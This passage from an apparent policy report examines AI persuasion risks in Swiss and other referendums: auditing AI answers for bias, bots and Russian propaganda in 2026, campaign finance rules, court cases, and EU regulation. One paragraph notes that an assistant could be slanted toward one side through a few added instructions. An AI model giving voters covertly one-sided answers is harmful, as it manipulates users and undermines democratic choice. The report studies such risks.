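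Without relying on an outside standard, an auditor can ask the same neutral question many times in German, French and Italian and check whether the answers differ between languages by more than chance. This test would miss a bias that is the same in every language. Someone who asks for arguments against a proposal should get them, so for questions that signal a preference, the auditor can instead check whether a request for arguments in favour produces an equally accurate and detailed answer. Makhortykh and colleagues propose regularly monitoring variation between groups of users, along with the quality of the answers and the transparency of the system.

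A model's own opinions don't show how well it explains a ballot proposal. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which several models had to take positions on statements from Danish candidate tests. A model that leans left on such statements may still explain a tax proposal fairly, and one that refuses to take positions may explain it badly.

The questions should also resemble what voters ask. AlgorithmWatch CH built its queries from the initiative's official name and terms its staff knew, then compared them with Google's data on search trends. People may phrase questions to a chatbot differently from search queries. *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026), a study by the German media regulator Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, examines whether people use keywords or full sentences for political questions and how often the chatbot then searches the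 web. Only the companies know how often voters ask each question, so an auditor may give a rare query as much weight as a common one.

An auditor could also randomly assign voters to read either the AI answer or the booklet and then compare their opinions. A difference would show that the choice of source affects opinions, but not which source was misleading, since the AI answer might have corrected a misleading claim in the booklet. To reliably detect a shift of two votes in every hundred, the experiment would need about 10,000 people in each group. A close reading of the answers could reveal a missing argument at far lower cost.

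## Bots, deepfakes and Russian propaganda in the Swiss votes of 2026

In two Swiss campaigns in 2026, people deliberately tried to influence voters, whereas any bias in an AI overview may be unintended. Anonymous accounts harassed opponents of the population cap before the June vote, and Russia openly supported the neutrality initiative before the September vote.

### Harassment before the June vote

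Opponents of the initiative to cap Switzerland's population at 10 million received a flood of comments, deepfakes and hate messages during the campaign. Graber describes massive use of bots (accounts run by software) in *Bot-Einsatz bei der Abstimmung zur 10-Millionen-Schweiz* and reports that the authorities suspect right-wing extremists. This suspicion does not implicate the Swiss People's Party, which launched the initiative.

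The government also recorded isolated state-sponsored influence operations during the campaign, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today* (2026), which does not name the state responsible. Before the vote, Pälvi Pulli had said that the authorities had noticed no disinformation campaign. Both statements could be true if the operations were too small to count as a disinformation campaign or if the authorities discovered them later.

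Hate messages probably persuade few people directly. But if they frighten politicians or ordinary users into silence, other voters hear less from that side.

Opponents of the initiative were still heard in the press. fög's *Abstimmungsmonitor Juni 2026* (2026) counted 1,200 items about the initiative in the Swiss media, more than for any other federal proposal since late 2018. Their average tone was −23 on a scale from −100 (entirely negative) to +100 (entirely positive). No scandal or revelation caused a jump in coverage, so the harassment does not seem to have become a dominant story before the vote. These figures do not show whether people withdrew from discussions on social media.

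The initiative failed with 45.2% in favour. gfs.bern's *Zusammenfassung der VOX-Analyse Juni 2026* (2026), based on a post-vote survey, suggests that many voters accepted the party's description of the problem but thought the cap was excessive and risky for the economy and foreign relations. Support was highest among the party's sympathisers, people on the far right, and voters with little trust in the government, the media or the European Union.

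Voters with no party ties narrowly supported the initiative. The bots could have influenced them, since earlier Swiss research suggests that a dominant message can move such voters. The party also had its own strategy for reaching them. According to fög, the media described its early campaign as strikingly moderate, and Swissinfo noted that the party talked about the problems of population growth instead of foreigners. The survey cannot separate these influences, partly because people who read a bot's comment often don't know that a bot posted it.

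The civilian service law on the same ballot would have been an easier target, because the result was closer and the Swiss media published only 182 items about it.

### Russia's open campaign on neutrality

The neutrality initiative was a reaction to Switzerland's decision in 2022 to adopt the European Union's sanctions against Russia. It would have banned sanctions against countries at war unless the United Nations had adopted them. It would also have restricted military cooperation with other countries unless Switzerland was attacked or an enemy was preparing to attack it. Russia therefore had an interest in a yes vote. The Swiss People's Party supported the initiative, while the government, parliament and all other major parties opposed it.

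On 31 July, Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova published a long Telegram post about the initiative. She compared current Swiss policy with the country's conduct in the Second World War, when it turned back Jewish refugees and bought Nazi gold. According to Bloomberg's *Swiss to Reject Stricter Neutrality in Vote Russia Wants to Sway* (2026), she ended the post with the date of the vote and the remark that the Swiss had to decide for themselves.

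In the University of St.Gallen's *Russian propaganda is also targeting Switzerland* (2026), Ulrich Schmid, a professor of Eastern European studies, accuses Zakharova of quoting selectively from the Bergier Report, a 25-volume study of the Swiss economy's role in the war. Her historical claims were largely accurate, so a fact-checker looking only for falsehoods might have found little to correct.

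On 4 August, the Kremlin-funded broadcaster RT published a commentary under the name Hans-Ueli Läppli, urging readers to side with the People's Party and its veteran politician Christoph Blocher. Le News reports that nobody can identify a journalist of that name, and that the surname recalls a naive soldier from Swiss comedy. Another article under the same name called for more activity on X, TikTok and Instagram.

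Other Russian material attacked Switzerland more generally. In a July report, the Russian and Belarusian foreign ministries complained that Swiss citizens had not voted on the sanctions. Schmid replies that the government imposed them under an existing law. Swissinfo also mentions the Russian embassy, a website called Pravda Schweiz, and a false story on Telegram that a Swiss drone had killed Russian children.

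RT had already tried to discredit Swiss institutions before the March vote on the broadcasting fee. It accused the public broadcaster of manipulating the population and published a screenshot of an advertisement as evidence. The broadcaster told Swissinfo that the screenshot was fake and that it runs no advertising on its online platforms.

### Covert operations and the role of AI

Swiss intelligence warned in August of a targeted Russian campaign that combined diplomatic interference, factual errors and propaganda, according to World Radio Switzerland's *Russia spreads lies hoping to sway vote*. Much of the campaign was public, appearing on RT and in Zakharova's posts. On the day of the vote, *Swiss democracy in the crosshairs of Russian propaganda* (von Wyl, 2026) reported that the authorities had also identified covert operations.

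The table shows how strong the evidence of AI use is for each activity.

| Activity | Evidence of AI use |
|---|---|
| March: fake screenshot in RT's article | Not established; ordinary image editing would be enough |
| June: deepfakes aimed at opponents | Documented, if Graber uses "deepfake" in its usual sense |
| June: bot comments and hate messages | Not established; simple software can post text written by people |
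| June: isolated state-sponsored operations | Not mentioned |
| September: Zakharova's post and the embassy's activity | Not mentioned |
| September: RT articles | Alleged by Schmid |
| September: Pravda Schweiz and the drone story | Not mentioned |
| September: covert operations | Not established |

Schmid writes that RT floods the news market with "AI-generated, off-the-shelf content" and presents the neutrality campaign as a current example of its methods. He doesn't say which articles a model wrote or how he can tell. He also calls Läppli an "avatar", but a person could have invented the Swiss name without AI.

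A language model would be useful for this work, but Russia did not need much text to get attention. The Swiss press strongly criticized Zakharova's post, and in doing so spread news of it far beyond her followers. Swissinfo points out that even a few Russian posts can reach a large audience through Swiss media and social networks.

### What the polls can and cannot show

Voters rejected the neutrality initiative on 27 September by 70.15% to 29.85%, according to the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) page *Neutrality* (2026). The table compares this result with two polls by the newspaper group Tamedia, using figures from Bloomberg's *Swiss Voters Set to Reject Stricter Neutrality, Early Poll Shows* (2026) and its August article. The last column leaves out people who did not choose a side.

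| | Yes | No | Neither | Yes among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll published in June | 34% | 54% | 12% | 39% |
| Poll published in August | 36% | 62% | 2% | 37% |
| Vote on 27 September | 29.85% | 70.15% | – | 30% |

Measured support rose by two points between the polls, mainly because fewer people were undecided. Among those who had chosen a side, it fell slightly. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. gfs.bern's *1. SRG trend survey on the federal vote of 27 September 2026* (2026) had a margin of error of ±2.8 points, even with 17,212 respondents.

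The fall to 30% in the vote is larger, but at least three explanations fit it, because nobody knows how the initiative would have done without Russia's involvement. If it would have received 29%, Russia added about one point but still failed to get it passed. If it would have received 30%, Russia had no effect. If it would have received 33%, a backlash lowered its share by about three points.

Urs Bieri of gfs.bern favours an interpretation closer to backlash. He told Swissinfo on the day of the vote that Russia's attempt to exert influence "did not go down well" (Rigendinger, 2026, *‘Russia’s attempt to exert influence did not go down well’*). Voters may well have resented the interference, but many of those who did would probably have voted no anyway. A backlash changes the result only if it turns supporters against the initiative or brings more opponents to the polls.

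Il Foglio's *The referendum in Switzerland on cooperation with NATO is an own goal* (2026) suggests that Russia's direct intervention was the main reason for the no vote, but gives no data for this. In the June poll, weeks before Zakharova's post, the initiative would have reached only 46% even if every undecided respondent had supported it. A backlash could have increased the majority against the initiative but probably did not create it.

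Political scientist Daniel Kübler leans towards no effect. In August, *«Ein Abstimmungsresultat kann man sich nicht erkaufen»* (Hubacher, 2026) quoted him as saying that opinions were already formed. Neutrality is a familiar subject and central to Swiss identity, so few voters would have needed RT's help to decide.

Support for initiatives usually falls during a campaign, and this decline could also have hidden a small gain from Russian propaganda. The yes side outspent its opponents, and pollster Fabio Wasserfallen thought this might narrow the gap, according to The Citizen's *Swiss to vote on whether to tighten neutrality* (2026). The gap grew, but nobody knows how much more it would have grown without the extra spending.

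An experiment could separate some of these explanations. For example, researchers could tell a random half of participants that the Russian foreign ministry supports an initiative, then ask everyone how they would vote. Daily interviews, like those by Petitpas and Sciarini, could show whether support changed after 31 July, but they could not separate the effect of Zakharova's post from that of the critical newspaper articles that followed.

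A post-vote survey could ask whether people had heard of Russia's position and whether it mattered to them, since gfs.bern writes new questions about the arguments on each proposal. The answers would be weak evidence, because voters who had always opposed the initiative might later name Russian interference as a reason.

### An endorsement that can backfire

An open Russian endorsement may work like the insurance industry's position in the 1988 Californian vote. Voters who know nothing about sanctions law can still take a cue from Moscow's support for a yes. Those who distrust the Russian government have a reason to vote no, which helps to explain why the endorsement might backfire.

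A covert campaign removes this cue. An argument from a supposed Swiss journalist, Hans-Ueli Läppli, may seem more trustworthy than the same argument from a foreign ministry, although readers could still see that RT had published it. Fake accounts can hide the connection to Russia completely. The reaction to Zakharova's post is therefore poor evidence of how voters respond when they don't know that a message comes from Russia.

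The neutrality vote was also hard for Russia to win, because Russia supported the yes side of an initiative, which faced status quo bias and needed a double majority. A referendum on new agreements with the European Union is due in 2027 or 2028, and the People's Party is already campaigning against them. If Russia wanted to block those agreements, it would only need to encourage a no vote.

Russia may have aims beyond winning a vote. Schmid told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that he expected the neutrality campaign to have little effect, but he sees it as part of a long-term effort to destabilise Switzerland. According to Swissinfo's summary of the debate, growing mistrust of the authorities and media is more likely than a direct change in political opinions.

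Mistrust could eventually influence votes too, since people who distrusted the government and media were more likely to support the population cap. But people may distrust the government because they already disagree with it about immigration. To find out whether propaganda reduces trust, researchers would have to track the same people's trust and exposure to propaganda over several years.

### The Swiss response

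The State Secretariat for Security Policy (SEPOS) coordinates the federal response. Its page *Combating influence activities and disinformation* (2024) says that influence activities matter most for security when a state uses them to undermine another country's democratic order. Open and legitimate advocacy is different because it contributes to public debate.

At the end of 2025, the Federal Council set up a working group of several government departments, led by SEPOS. Its tasks are to assess the threat, coordinate the administration's work, cooperate with other countries, propose measures and raise awareness. The group may play a smaller role in cases like the June harassment, because SEPOS focuses on foreign states, while the main suspects were right-wing extremists.

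The government also warns the public directly. Federal Councillor Martin Pfister said in a speech reported by Swissinfo that Russia had increasingly been attacking Switzerland with influence operations since 2022. SEPOS says there is no evidence so far that Russia has decisively influenced a Swiss popular vote. It wants to use countermeasures cautiously, because frequent warnings could make the threat seem larger than it is.

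A warning that identifies the source of a covert message lets voters consider that source when they judge the message. But the government takes a side in every federal vote. When its intelligence service warned that Russia wanted voters to approve the neutrality initiative, the warning also helped the government's campaign against it. Supporters of an initiative are more likely to believe such a warning if the authorities publish evidence that others can check, such as a list of the accounts involved.

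The authorities also need to discover influence operations before a vote if they are to warn voters in time. SEPOS's draft security strategy proposes closer monitoring of these operations, public warnings and more scrutiny of large online platforms. Parliament is considering tougher measures, including monitoring social media and identifying the foreign actors behind a campaign. Le News reports that the measures could give the intelligence service more money or powers. Because covert accounts often pose as Swiss citizens, officials looking for them would inevitably examine real citizens' posts too.

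*Strengthening Swiss Democratic Resilience in the Digital Age* (Serrano, Mendiola Ardanza and colleagues, 2026), a student report from the Geneva Graduate Institute, recommends a specialised agency modelled on Viginum, the French agency that deals with foreign digital interference. It describes the present Swiss system as fragmented between the Federal Chancellery, the intelligence service and the communications regulator. It also recommends a permanent pre-election procedure to replace the occasional meetings that officials held with Meta, Google and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in 2019 and 2023.

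Both of those years had federal elections. A procedure that applied only to elections would miss most Swiss voting days. Serrano and colleagues themselves warn that frequent popular votes give foreign operations a predictable schedule. The authorities also know these dates at least four months ahead, so before each campaign begins they could arrange contacts with the platforms and a way to publish evidence.

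## Rules on campaign money and political advertising

Authorities gain little by contacting platforms before a campaign unless they also have rules to enforce. Most existing rules for popular votes govern who gives money, how much a campaign may spend and what the money may buy. Three tests help show whether these or newer rules could limit the risk from AI persuasion.

The coverage test identifies which of the four channels a rule applies to: campaign chatbots, AI-written or AI-targeted advertising, AI assistants and AI overviews, or fake accounts and synthetic media. The speed test is whether an authority could discover a breach and act on it before the vote, which matters because campaigns last only weeks. The legality test is whether courts would uphold the rule. Arguments about a ballot question are political speech, which many constitutions strongly protect.

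### Disclosure of donors and budgets

Swiss federal law has required campaigns to disclose their funding since 2022, according to the Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Transparency rules*. The duty applies to anyone who spends more than 50,000 francs on a campaign for a federal vote. Article 76c of the Swiss Confederation's *Federal Act of 17 December 1976 on Political Rights* (1976) covers individuals and companies as well as political organisations. They must report their budgeted and final income and every donation above 15,000 francs.

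The Swiss Federal Audit Office publishes campaign budgets at least 30 days before the vote, about when the first voters receive their ballot papers, so the timetable suits a short campaign. For the two votes of September 2025, campaigners declared 8.34 million francs, according to the office's *Transparency in political funding* (2025). The total may count some money twice, and campaigners are responsible for the accuracy of their own figures.

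Campaigners declared about 11 million francs before the four votes of 8 March 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss March 8 vote campaigns cost CHF11 million*. Supporters of separate taxation for spouses declared 900,000 francs and opponents 500,000. Opponents of a climate fund declared 1.2 million, twice as much as its supporters. Nobody registered any money for the cash initiative or parliament's counter-proposal. An empty entry can mean that nobody campaigned, that every campaign stayed below 50,000 francs, or that someone failed to report.

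The public now knows who gave about two thirds of the money for these campaigns, according to Swissinfo's *What role does money play in Swiss politics?*, but the oversight body says the information is still incomplete. SwissCommunity's *Transparent election campaign funding an important first in Swiss democracy* found that some donors named in the register for the 2023 election were organisations whose own backers remained unknown.

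In California, a committee must register once it raises $2,000 in a year, and must name everyone who gives it $100 or more. In the 90 days before an election, it must report each contribution of $1,000 or more within 24 hours. Its advertisements must name its three largest donors of at least $50,000.

Disclosure can give voters a cue about how to vote, as the insurance industry's known position did in California in 1988. The disclosure rule covers a campaign's chatbots and advertising if the campaign spends enough. It does not cover an AI assistant's answers, and people who run fake accounts are unlikely to file a report.

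AI can help a campaign have a large effect while spending less than the Swiss threshold of 50,000 francs, but only if the campaign already has an audience. Chen, Kalla and colleagues recorded a computing cost of five cents per conversation. At that rate, 50,000 francs would pay for more than a million conversations, enough for about one in five eligible Swiss voters. But finding people willing to talk costs far more. The same researchers estimated a cost of $48 to $74 for each vote gained, so the money would bring in only around 1,000 votes.

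A thousand votes can still decide a cantonal or communal ballot question. The federal disclosure duty does not apply to these questions, and only some cantons have their own disclosure rules.

### Three American cases about ballot questions

US law allows limits on contributions to candidates because a politician may repay a large donor with favours. A ballot measure elects no one who could repay a donor, and the Supreme Court has relied on this difference in rulings that make limits on campaigning much harder to defend in popular votes than in elections.

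In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the court struck down, by five votes to four, a Massachusetts law that made it a crime for banks and other companies to spend money on most ballot questions that did not materially affect their business. Several companies had wanted to campaign against a proposed graduated income tax. The court held that speech on a public question is valuable because it informs voters, whether the speaker is a person or a corporation. The majority wrote that the risk of corruption "simply is not present in a popular vote on a public issue".

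Massachusetts also argued that wealthy companies might drown out other voices. The majority replied that the state had produced no evidence that this had happened. It added that advertising might well influence the result, but its power to persuade was "hardly a reason to suppress it".

That reasoning would be a serious obstacle to a law against persuasive chatbots. Experiments showing that a chatbot changes opinions would not be enough to justify one, because the court regards changing opinions as the purpose of political speech. However, the majority said it would consider evidence that corporate advocacy threatened to undermine the democratic process. A state would therefore need to show a harm beyond persuasion, such as large-scale deception, and nobody has yet documented a harm of that kind in an American ballot campaign that used AI.

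In *Citizens Against Rent Control v. Berkeley* (1981), the US Supreme Court struck down a local limit of $250 on contributions to ballot measure committees by eight votes to one. A group opposing rent control had accepted nine larger donations. A rich person could legally have spent any amount alone, so the limit restricted only people who wanted to pool their money. The city said it wanted voters to know who was behind a campaign, but it already required committees to disclose their donors.

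These two judgments rule out most American limits on what a ballot campaign may raise or spend, but they are more favourable to disclosure rules. The *Bellotti* majority noted that a state may require advertisements to identify their source so that voters can judge the arguments.

*McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) also limited disclosure rules. Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and Ohio fined her $100 because they lacked her name and address. The court ruled for her by seven votes to two. It held that anonymous pamphlets have an honourable place in American politics and that a private citizen's name adds little to the argument when readers don't know the person. It also reasoned that Ohio could punish fraud directly without banning every anonymous leaflet.

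A person who builds a small chatbot at home to argue against a school tax resembles McIntyre more than a bank. A state could probably require a well-funded committee to identify itself in its chatbot's conversations, but a court might strike down a rule that applied to everyone. Lowering the financial threshold for reporting to catch cheap AI campaigns carries a similar risk. In *Sampson v. Buescher* (2010), a federal appeals court ruled that Colorado could not impose its reporting rules on a few neighbours who had raised a small sum to stop a town from annexing their area.

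### Spending limits in other countries

Limits on campaign spending are legal in many other countries, but the British referendum on European Union membership shows that enforcement can be slow. Each of the two official campaigns could spend up to £7 million before the vote in June 2016. In July 2018, two years after Vote Leave won, the Electoral Commission found that it had exceeded its limit by almost £450,000, because spending it had coordinated with a smaller group, BeLeave, counted toward the total. The commission fined Vote Leave £61,000.

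A spending limit covers campaign chatbots and advertising. It can stop one side from buying far more postage or airtime than the other, but it restrains AI much less, because a campaign could hold thousands of AI conversations for little money. If AI also made each message more persuasive, both sides could gain influence without spending more.

### Broadcast bans and public money

Switzerland, Ireland and the United Kingdom all ban paid political advertising on television and radio. Regulators can enforce the ban quickly because they have few licensed broadcasters to watch. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the British ban by nine votes to eight. The majority accepted that broadcasting is especially influential and that rich groups could dominate it without a ban. In the US, where television is usually a ballot campaign's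 main expense, *Bellotti* would make such a ban very hard to defend.

Some countries also regulate unpaid airtime. For Italy's constitutional referendum of March 2026, the communications regulator AGCOM's *Delibera n. 37/26/CONS* (2026) required private national broadcasters to divide the time in their political discussion programmes equally between the yes and no sides. If one side declined to appear, the other received no extra time.

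These rules barely affect any of the four channels of AI persuasion, except when a broadcaster shows an AI-written advertisement or a deepfake. They still matter because voters who hear both sides on television are better able to resist a one-sided message elsewhere. Italian regulators can order a broadcaster to correct an imbalance, but for this referendum AGCOM only invited social media platforms to follow two of the rules, those on government communication and opinion polls.

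Ireland bars its government from spending public money to promote one side of a referendum. In 1995 the government set aside £500,000 to promote a yes vote in a referendum on legalising divorce. Patricia McKenna, a member of the European Parliament, challenged this, and the Supreme Court ruled in her favour a week before the vote. The court held that because taxpayers were on both sides of the question, spending their money on only one side treated them unequally and interfered with the democratic process. Ministers could still campaign without public money.

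Ireland's McKenna principle, which bars the government from spending public money to promote one side of a referendum, would cover a chatbot or advertisement that the government paid for, whatever technology it used. Irish courts can apply the principle quickly. In November 2012, two days before a referendum on children's rights, the Supreme Court found that the government's publicly funded information was not impartial. But some voters had already read the material. Voters approved the proposal, as they had approved divorce by only about 9,000 votes in 1995 after the McKenna ruling, and the courts let both results stand.

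Switzerland could not easily copy the Irish rule. Its state-funded official booklet contains the government's recommendation, and removing that recommendation would take away a cue that many voters use. The rule also does not limit private money, whether domestic or foreign.

### Foreign money

US federal law bans foreign donations to candidates but not to ballot measure campaigns. According to Ballotpedia, the Federal Election Commission confirmed this in 2021 in a case about a Montana initiative on mining permits. Voters had rejected the initiative in 2018, after its opponents received money from Sandfire, the Canadian subsidiary of an Australian mining company.

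In July 2026, the House of Representatives unanimously passed H.R. 3535, a bill that would extend the ban to state and local ballot measures. Ballotpedia's *U.S. House passes bill banning foreign contributions* (2026) reports that the bill then went to the Senate. By that time, 25 states had passed their own bans. Eighteen of these cover both direct and indirect donations. The other seven cover only direct donations, so a foreign donor may be able to avoid these bans by giving through an American organisation.

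Most of the bans are recent. California barred foreign governments and other foreign principals in 2021 (MultiState 2021) and later extended its law to foreign nationals. According to Ballotpedia's *Laws governing foreign spending in ballot measure campaigns*, nine states passed bans in 2025. Five of those nine do not let citizens propose statewide initiatives, so their bans mainly affect measures from the legislature. In 2026, Alabama, Iowa, Nebraska and New Hampshire enacted or expanded bans, and Arizona's legislature put one on the November ballot.

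The argument for these laws is that foreigners have no claim to take part in a country's self-government. Von Spakovsky (2021), in *Barring Foreigners from Participating in Referenda Elections*, argues that the reasons for excluding them from candidate elections apply equally to referendums. Those reasons seem even stronger for referendums, because people who vote on a ballot measure are making the law themselves. The reasoning in *Bellotti* counts against these laws, since voters can learn from an argument wherever it comes from.

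Courts have not settled whether states may ban foreign money in ballot campaigns. Ohio made foreign donations to these campaigns a crime in 2024, and a divided appeals court let the state enforce the law during a legal challenge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ohio Can Bar Foreign Nationals’ Campaign Giving* (2025). Federal courts blocked a broader ban that Maine voters approved in 2023, partly because it covered American companies in which a foreign government owned as little as 5%.

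Article 76h of Switzerland's political rights act (reproduced in International IDEA's *Political Finance Database*) forbids campaigners to accept anonymous donations or donations from abroad, except from Swiss citizens living there. The ban would apply if a foreign state secretly paid a Swiss committee to run a chatbot. It did not apply to Russia's main activities in the neutrality campaign, a Telegram post by Maria Zakharova and articles by RT, because these were not donations.

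If a foreign AI company gave a campaign committee free use of its best model, this could count as a non-monetary donation from abroad. Selling the committee access at the normal price would not count, and neither would offering voters an assistant whose answers favoured one side.

### The EU regulation on political advertising

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), which was designed for online campaigns, has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission. It covers advertising on behalf of political actors, and any other message designed and likely to influence voting behaviour, legislation, an election, or a national, regional or local referendum. A committee that exists only to influence a referendum counts as a political actor.

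Under the EU regulation, every paid political advertisement must carry a label that identifies its sponsor and the vote it concerns. A fuller notice must state how much the advertisement cost, where the money came from and, where technically feasible, how many people saw it. In the three months before a vote, advertising services may serve only EU citizens, resident foreigners entitled to vote in it, and EU organisations not controlled by anyone outside the EU. In a country with four voting days a year, like Switzerland, this restriction would apply almost all year. Switzerland is not an EU member, so the regulation does not cover advertising aimed only at Swiss voters.

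The strictest rules cover targeting, which means using personal data to choose who sees an online advertisement. An advertiser may target people only with data collected from them, and only if they have explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. The rules forbid profiling people by sensitive characteristics such as political opinions, religion or ethnic origin, even with consent. The advertiser must also disclose whether it used AI to target or deliver the message, but these provisions do not require it to say whether AI wrote the text.

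The regulation comes closer than most campaign law to passing the speed test. In the last month before a referendum, large publishers must deal with complaints within 48 hours if the complaints contain enough information. All but the smallest companies must also answer the authorities within 48 hours. Researchers and journalists may have to wait up to a month for the data they request, so it could easily arrive after the vote.

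The definition excludes opinions that people express in a personal capacity, most editorial content in the media, and ordinary posts that nobody paid for. Private messages and phone calls are also exempt from the transparency rules unless a political advertising service is involved. Without these exceptions, the regulation would restrict everyday political conversation and be much harder to defend in court.

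### After Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertisements

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU, and Meta made the same decision in July 2025, according to PulseZ. Meta stopped on 6 October 2025, four days before the EU's regulation on political advertising (TTPA) took full effect. Meta complained of "an untenable level of complexity and legal uncertainty", according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks political ads in EU as TTPA regulation takes effect*. Both companies still carry political advertisements outside the EU.

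A law meant to make online political advertising transparent therefore removed much of it from the largest platforms. This helped some campaigners and hurt others. Bloomberg Government's *Dutch Far Right Gets Unexpected Boost From AI, Political Ad Ban* (2025) reports that Denk, a small Dutch party that mostly represents minorities, lost one of its most powerful campaign tools three weeks before an election. The party had used Meta's data to reach people interested in Arabic pop music and Turkish television dramas.

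The public also lost information when Google deleted seven years of records on European political advertising, a decision that AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025) criticises. The article also examines 65 campaigns that disclosed their own advertising before the Dutch election. Only 43 named the media they used, and the largest campaign, at €2.4 million, was not among them. A planned EU repository of online political advertisements could eventually close this gap.

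According to the same article, campaigns in a typical election spent only about 7% of their Meta budgets on advertisements with three or more targeting criteria, so there may not have been much targeting to prevent. This is consistent with the experiments in which personal tailoring added little to a chatbot's effect. The strictest part of the regulation may therefore address one of the less important risks.

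Meta's ban did not stop all political advertisements. In January, before Hungary's 2026 election, 14 candidates of the governing party placed 181 of them on Facebook, according to a count by the research organisation Political Capital in SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban*. Meta removed only 19, and the rest avoided explicit party branding. A pro-government group placed another 183, worth at least €200,000. The civil liberties organisation Liberties reports that Meta eventually classified 84% of these as political, but often after many voters had seen them.

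Other campaigning moved to unpaid content. EDMO's *The Houdini ads* describes how pro-government accounts in Hungary turned to angrier posts and friendly influencers. In the Netherlands, two far-right members of parliament secretly ran a Facebook page that used AI to make racist images and attacks on politicians. According to AlgoSoc's article, the page attracted more engagement than any national politician's page until journalists exposed it. It needed no advertising budget, so a rule about paid advertisements would not have stopped it.

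### Two referendums without Meta and Google advertising

These examples come from elections. Italy's referendum on judicial reform, held on 22 and 23 March 2026, was one of the first large popular votes after the two companies withdrew. Voters rejected the reform, with 53.75% against on a turnout of 58.9%. Shortly afterwards, the regulator, AGCOM, commissioned a survey of about 4,000 adults on which sources they had used to decide, and it published the results in *Il consumo di informazione politico-elettorale durante la campagna referendaria 2026* (2026).

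| Source of information about the referendum | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Television | 58.7% |
| Internet, all sources together | 46.2% |
| Family and friends | 25.1% |
| Social networks | 17.6% |
| Search engines | 12.7% |
| AI chatbots | 2.4% |

Television led even though Italians normally use the internet more than television for news. The change may have nothing to do with the loss of online advertising, since respondents were not asked about it and people may trust television more before an important vote. The figure for chatbots is also a low estimate of AI use, because respondents could name at most three sources and anyone who had read an AI overview would probably have answered "search engine".

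Even without the advertisements, people still fought over the reform on social media. Members of the European Parliament complained that Meta had placed a "false information" screen over a video in which the historian Alessandro Barbero argued against the reform (Eunews, *Barbero censored by Meta over justice referendum*, 2026). The European Commission replied that it was already investigating whether Meta demoted political content. That investigation had begun in April 2024, and Eunews reported the reply in May 2026, more than seven weeks after the vote.

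The referendum does not show whether the withdrawal of advertising changed any votes. The vote was also unusually prominent. PBS's *Italian voters reject judicial reform in setback for Meloni* describes it as having become a test of confidence in Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni, so most voters had a strong cue from their party.

Slovenia voted even sooner after the companies withdrew. In November 2025, voters rejected a law on assisted dying that parliament had passed in July. JURIST's *Slovenia rejects assisted dying law in referendum* (2025) reports that civil groups had forced the vote with the support of 46,000 people, and that the Catholic Church also opposed the law. Organisations with members and congregations can reach people without buying online advertisements. The loss of cheap advertising may most hurt new committees campaigning on technical questions, because they have no existing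 members to contact.

### When persuasion is a private conversation

Campaign law mostly uses money as a sign of influence. This works for posters and television, where reaching more people usually costs more, but it works less well for a chatbot that costs little to run and that voters already use. The table shows how each kind of rule would apply to a campaign's own chatbot and to an AI assistant that a voter consults.

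| Rule | Campaign's own chatbot | AI assistant that a voter consults |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of donors and budgets | Applies above the spending threshold, but does not cover what the chatbot tells people | Does not apply to ordinary answers |
| Spending limit | Applies, but conversations use up little of the limit | Does not apply to ordinary answers |
| Broadcast ban | Does not apply | Does not apply |
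| Ban on public money for one side | Applies if the state pays | Applies only if the state pays for one-sided answers |
| Ban on foreign money | Applies to foreign donations, and in some US states to direct foreign spending | Probably does not apply to a foreign company's normal service |
| EU labels for political advertising | Probably apply if the campaign pays another company to run the conversations | Do not apply to ordinary answers |

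The first column is less worrying than it looks. The group behind the Wisconsin chatbot needed a mass texting campaign and a company to provide the assistant, and an auditor can check the invoices for both. As long as campaigns have to pay to attract people, disclosure rules will cover most of the large ones.

A campaign that already has an audience could avoid more of the rules. Under the EU regulation, a committee that runs a chatbot on its own website is acting in-house, so only the targeting rules apply. The company that supplies the underlying model may also be exempt, since the regulation excludes computer services that have no direct influence on a message. The separate EU AI Act generally requires that voters be told the chatbot is a machine, but they may not learn who paid for it.

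AI assistants are the largest gap in these rules. If an assistant's answers favour one side by accident, there is no sponsor or payment to disclose. A company could also bias an assistant deliberately by adding a few sentences to the assistant's instructions, as Velez and colleagues did in their experiment on basic income. That would probably meet the EU's definition of political advertising, but again only the targeting rules would apply. American law might treat part of the company's costs as campaign spending if the intent could be proved, but adding a few sentences would cost very little.

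Proof would be difficult in either case. Even a targeted advertisement may leave a record in a public archive, but a private conversation does not. Voters have no way of knowing that thousands of others received the same slanted answer, and the 48-hour deadline for complaints helps little if nobody knows there is something to complain about.

Lawmakers could require campaigns to report once they reach a certain number of voters, instead of once they spend a certain amount. For example, a campaign whose chatbot had talked with more than 10,000 voters might have to register, name its backers and publish the chatbot's instructions, however little it had spent. A high threshold would exempt people like Margaret McIntyre, who was fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A campaign could count its own chatbot's conversations, but only the company that runs a general-purpose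 AI assistant has those records for the assistant.

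## Rules for AI companies, platforms and synthetic media

Campaign finance law mostly doesn't cover what an AI assistant tells its users, so some lawmakers have written rules for the technology itself. Like campaign finance rules, these need to cover the right conduct, work quickly enough and be legal.

### Referendums in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Under point 8(b) of its high-risk list, these include AI systems intended to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. They are listed because of the risk of undue outside interference with the right to vote and of harm to democracy and the rule of law, according to Recital 62. The category excludes systems whose output voters never see directly, such as software that schedules a campaign's volunteers.

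Whether a system is covered depends largely on the word "intended", which the European Commission addressed in draft guidelines in 2026. *Intentionality Unlocked* (EPD, 2026) analyses the draft for a European network of democracy organisations. Under the draft, a system must be directed towards influencing voters, not merely capable of it. It does not have to succeed, and it does not matter whether a party, an agency or an advocacy group runs it. The table combines the draft's examples with those on the Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page.

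| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot that argues for a candidate or policy | Yes |
| AI that chooses who sees a political advertisement | Yes |
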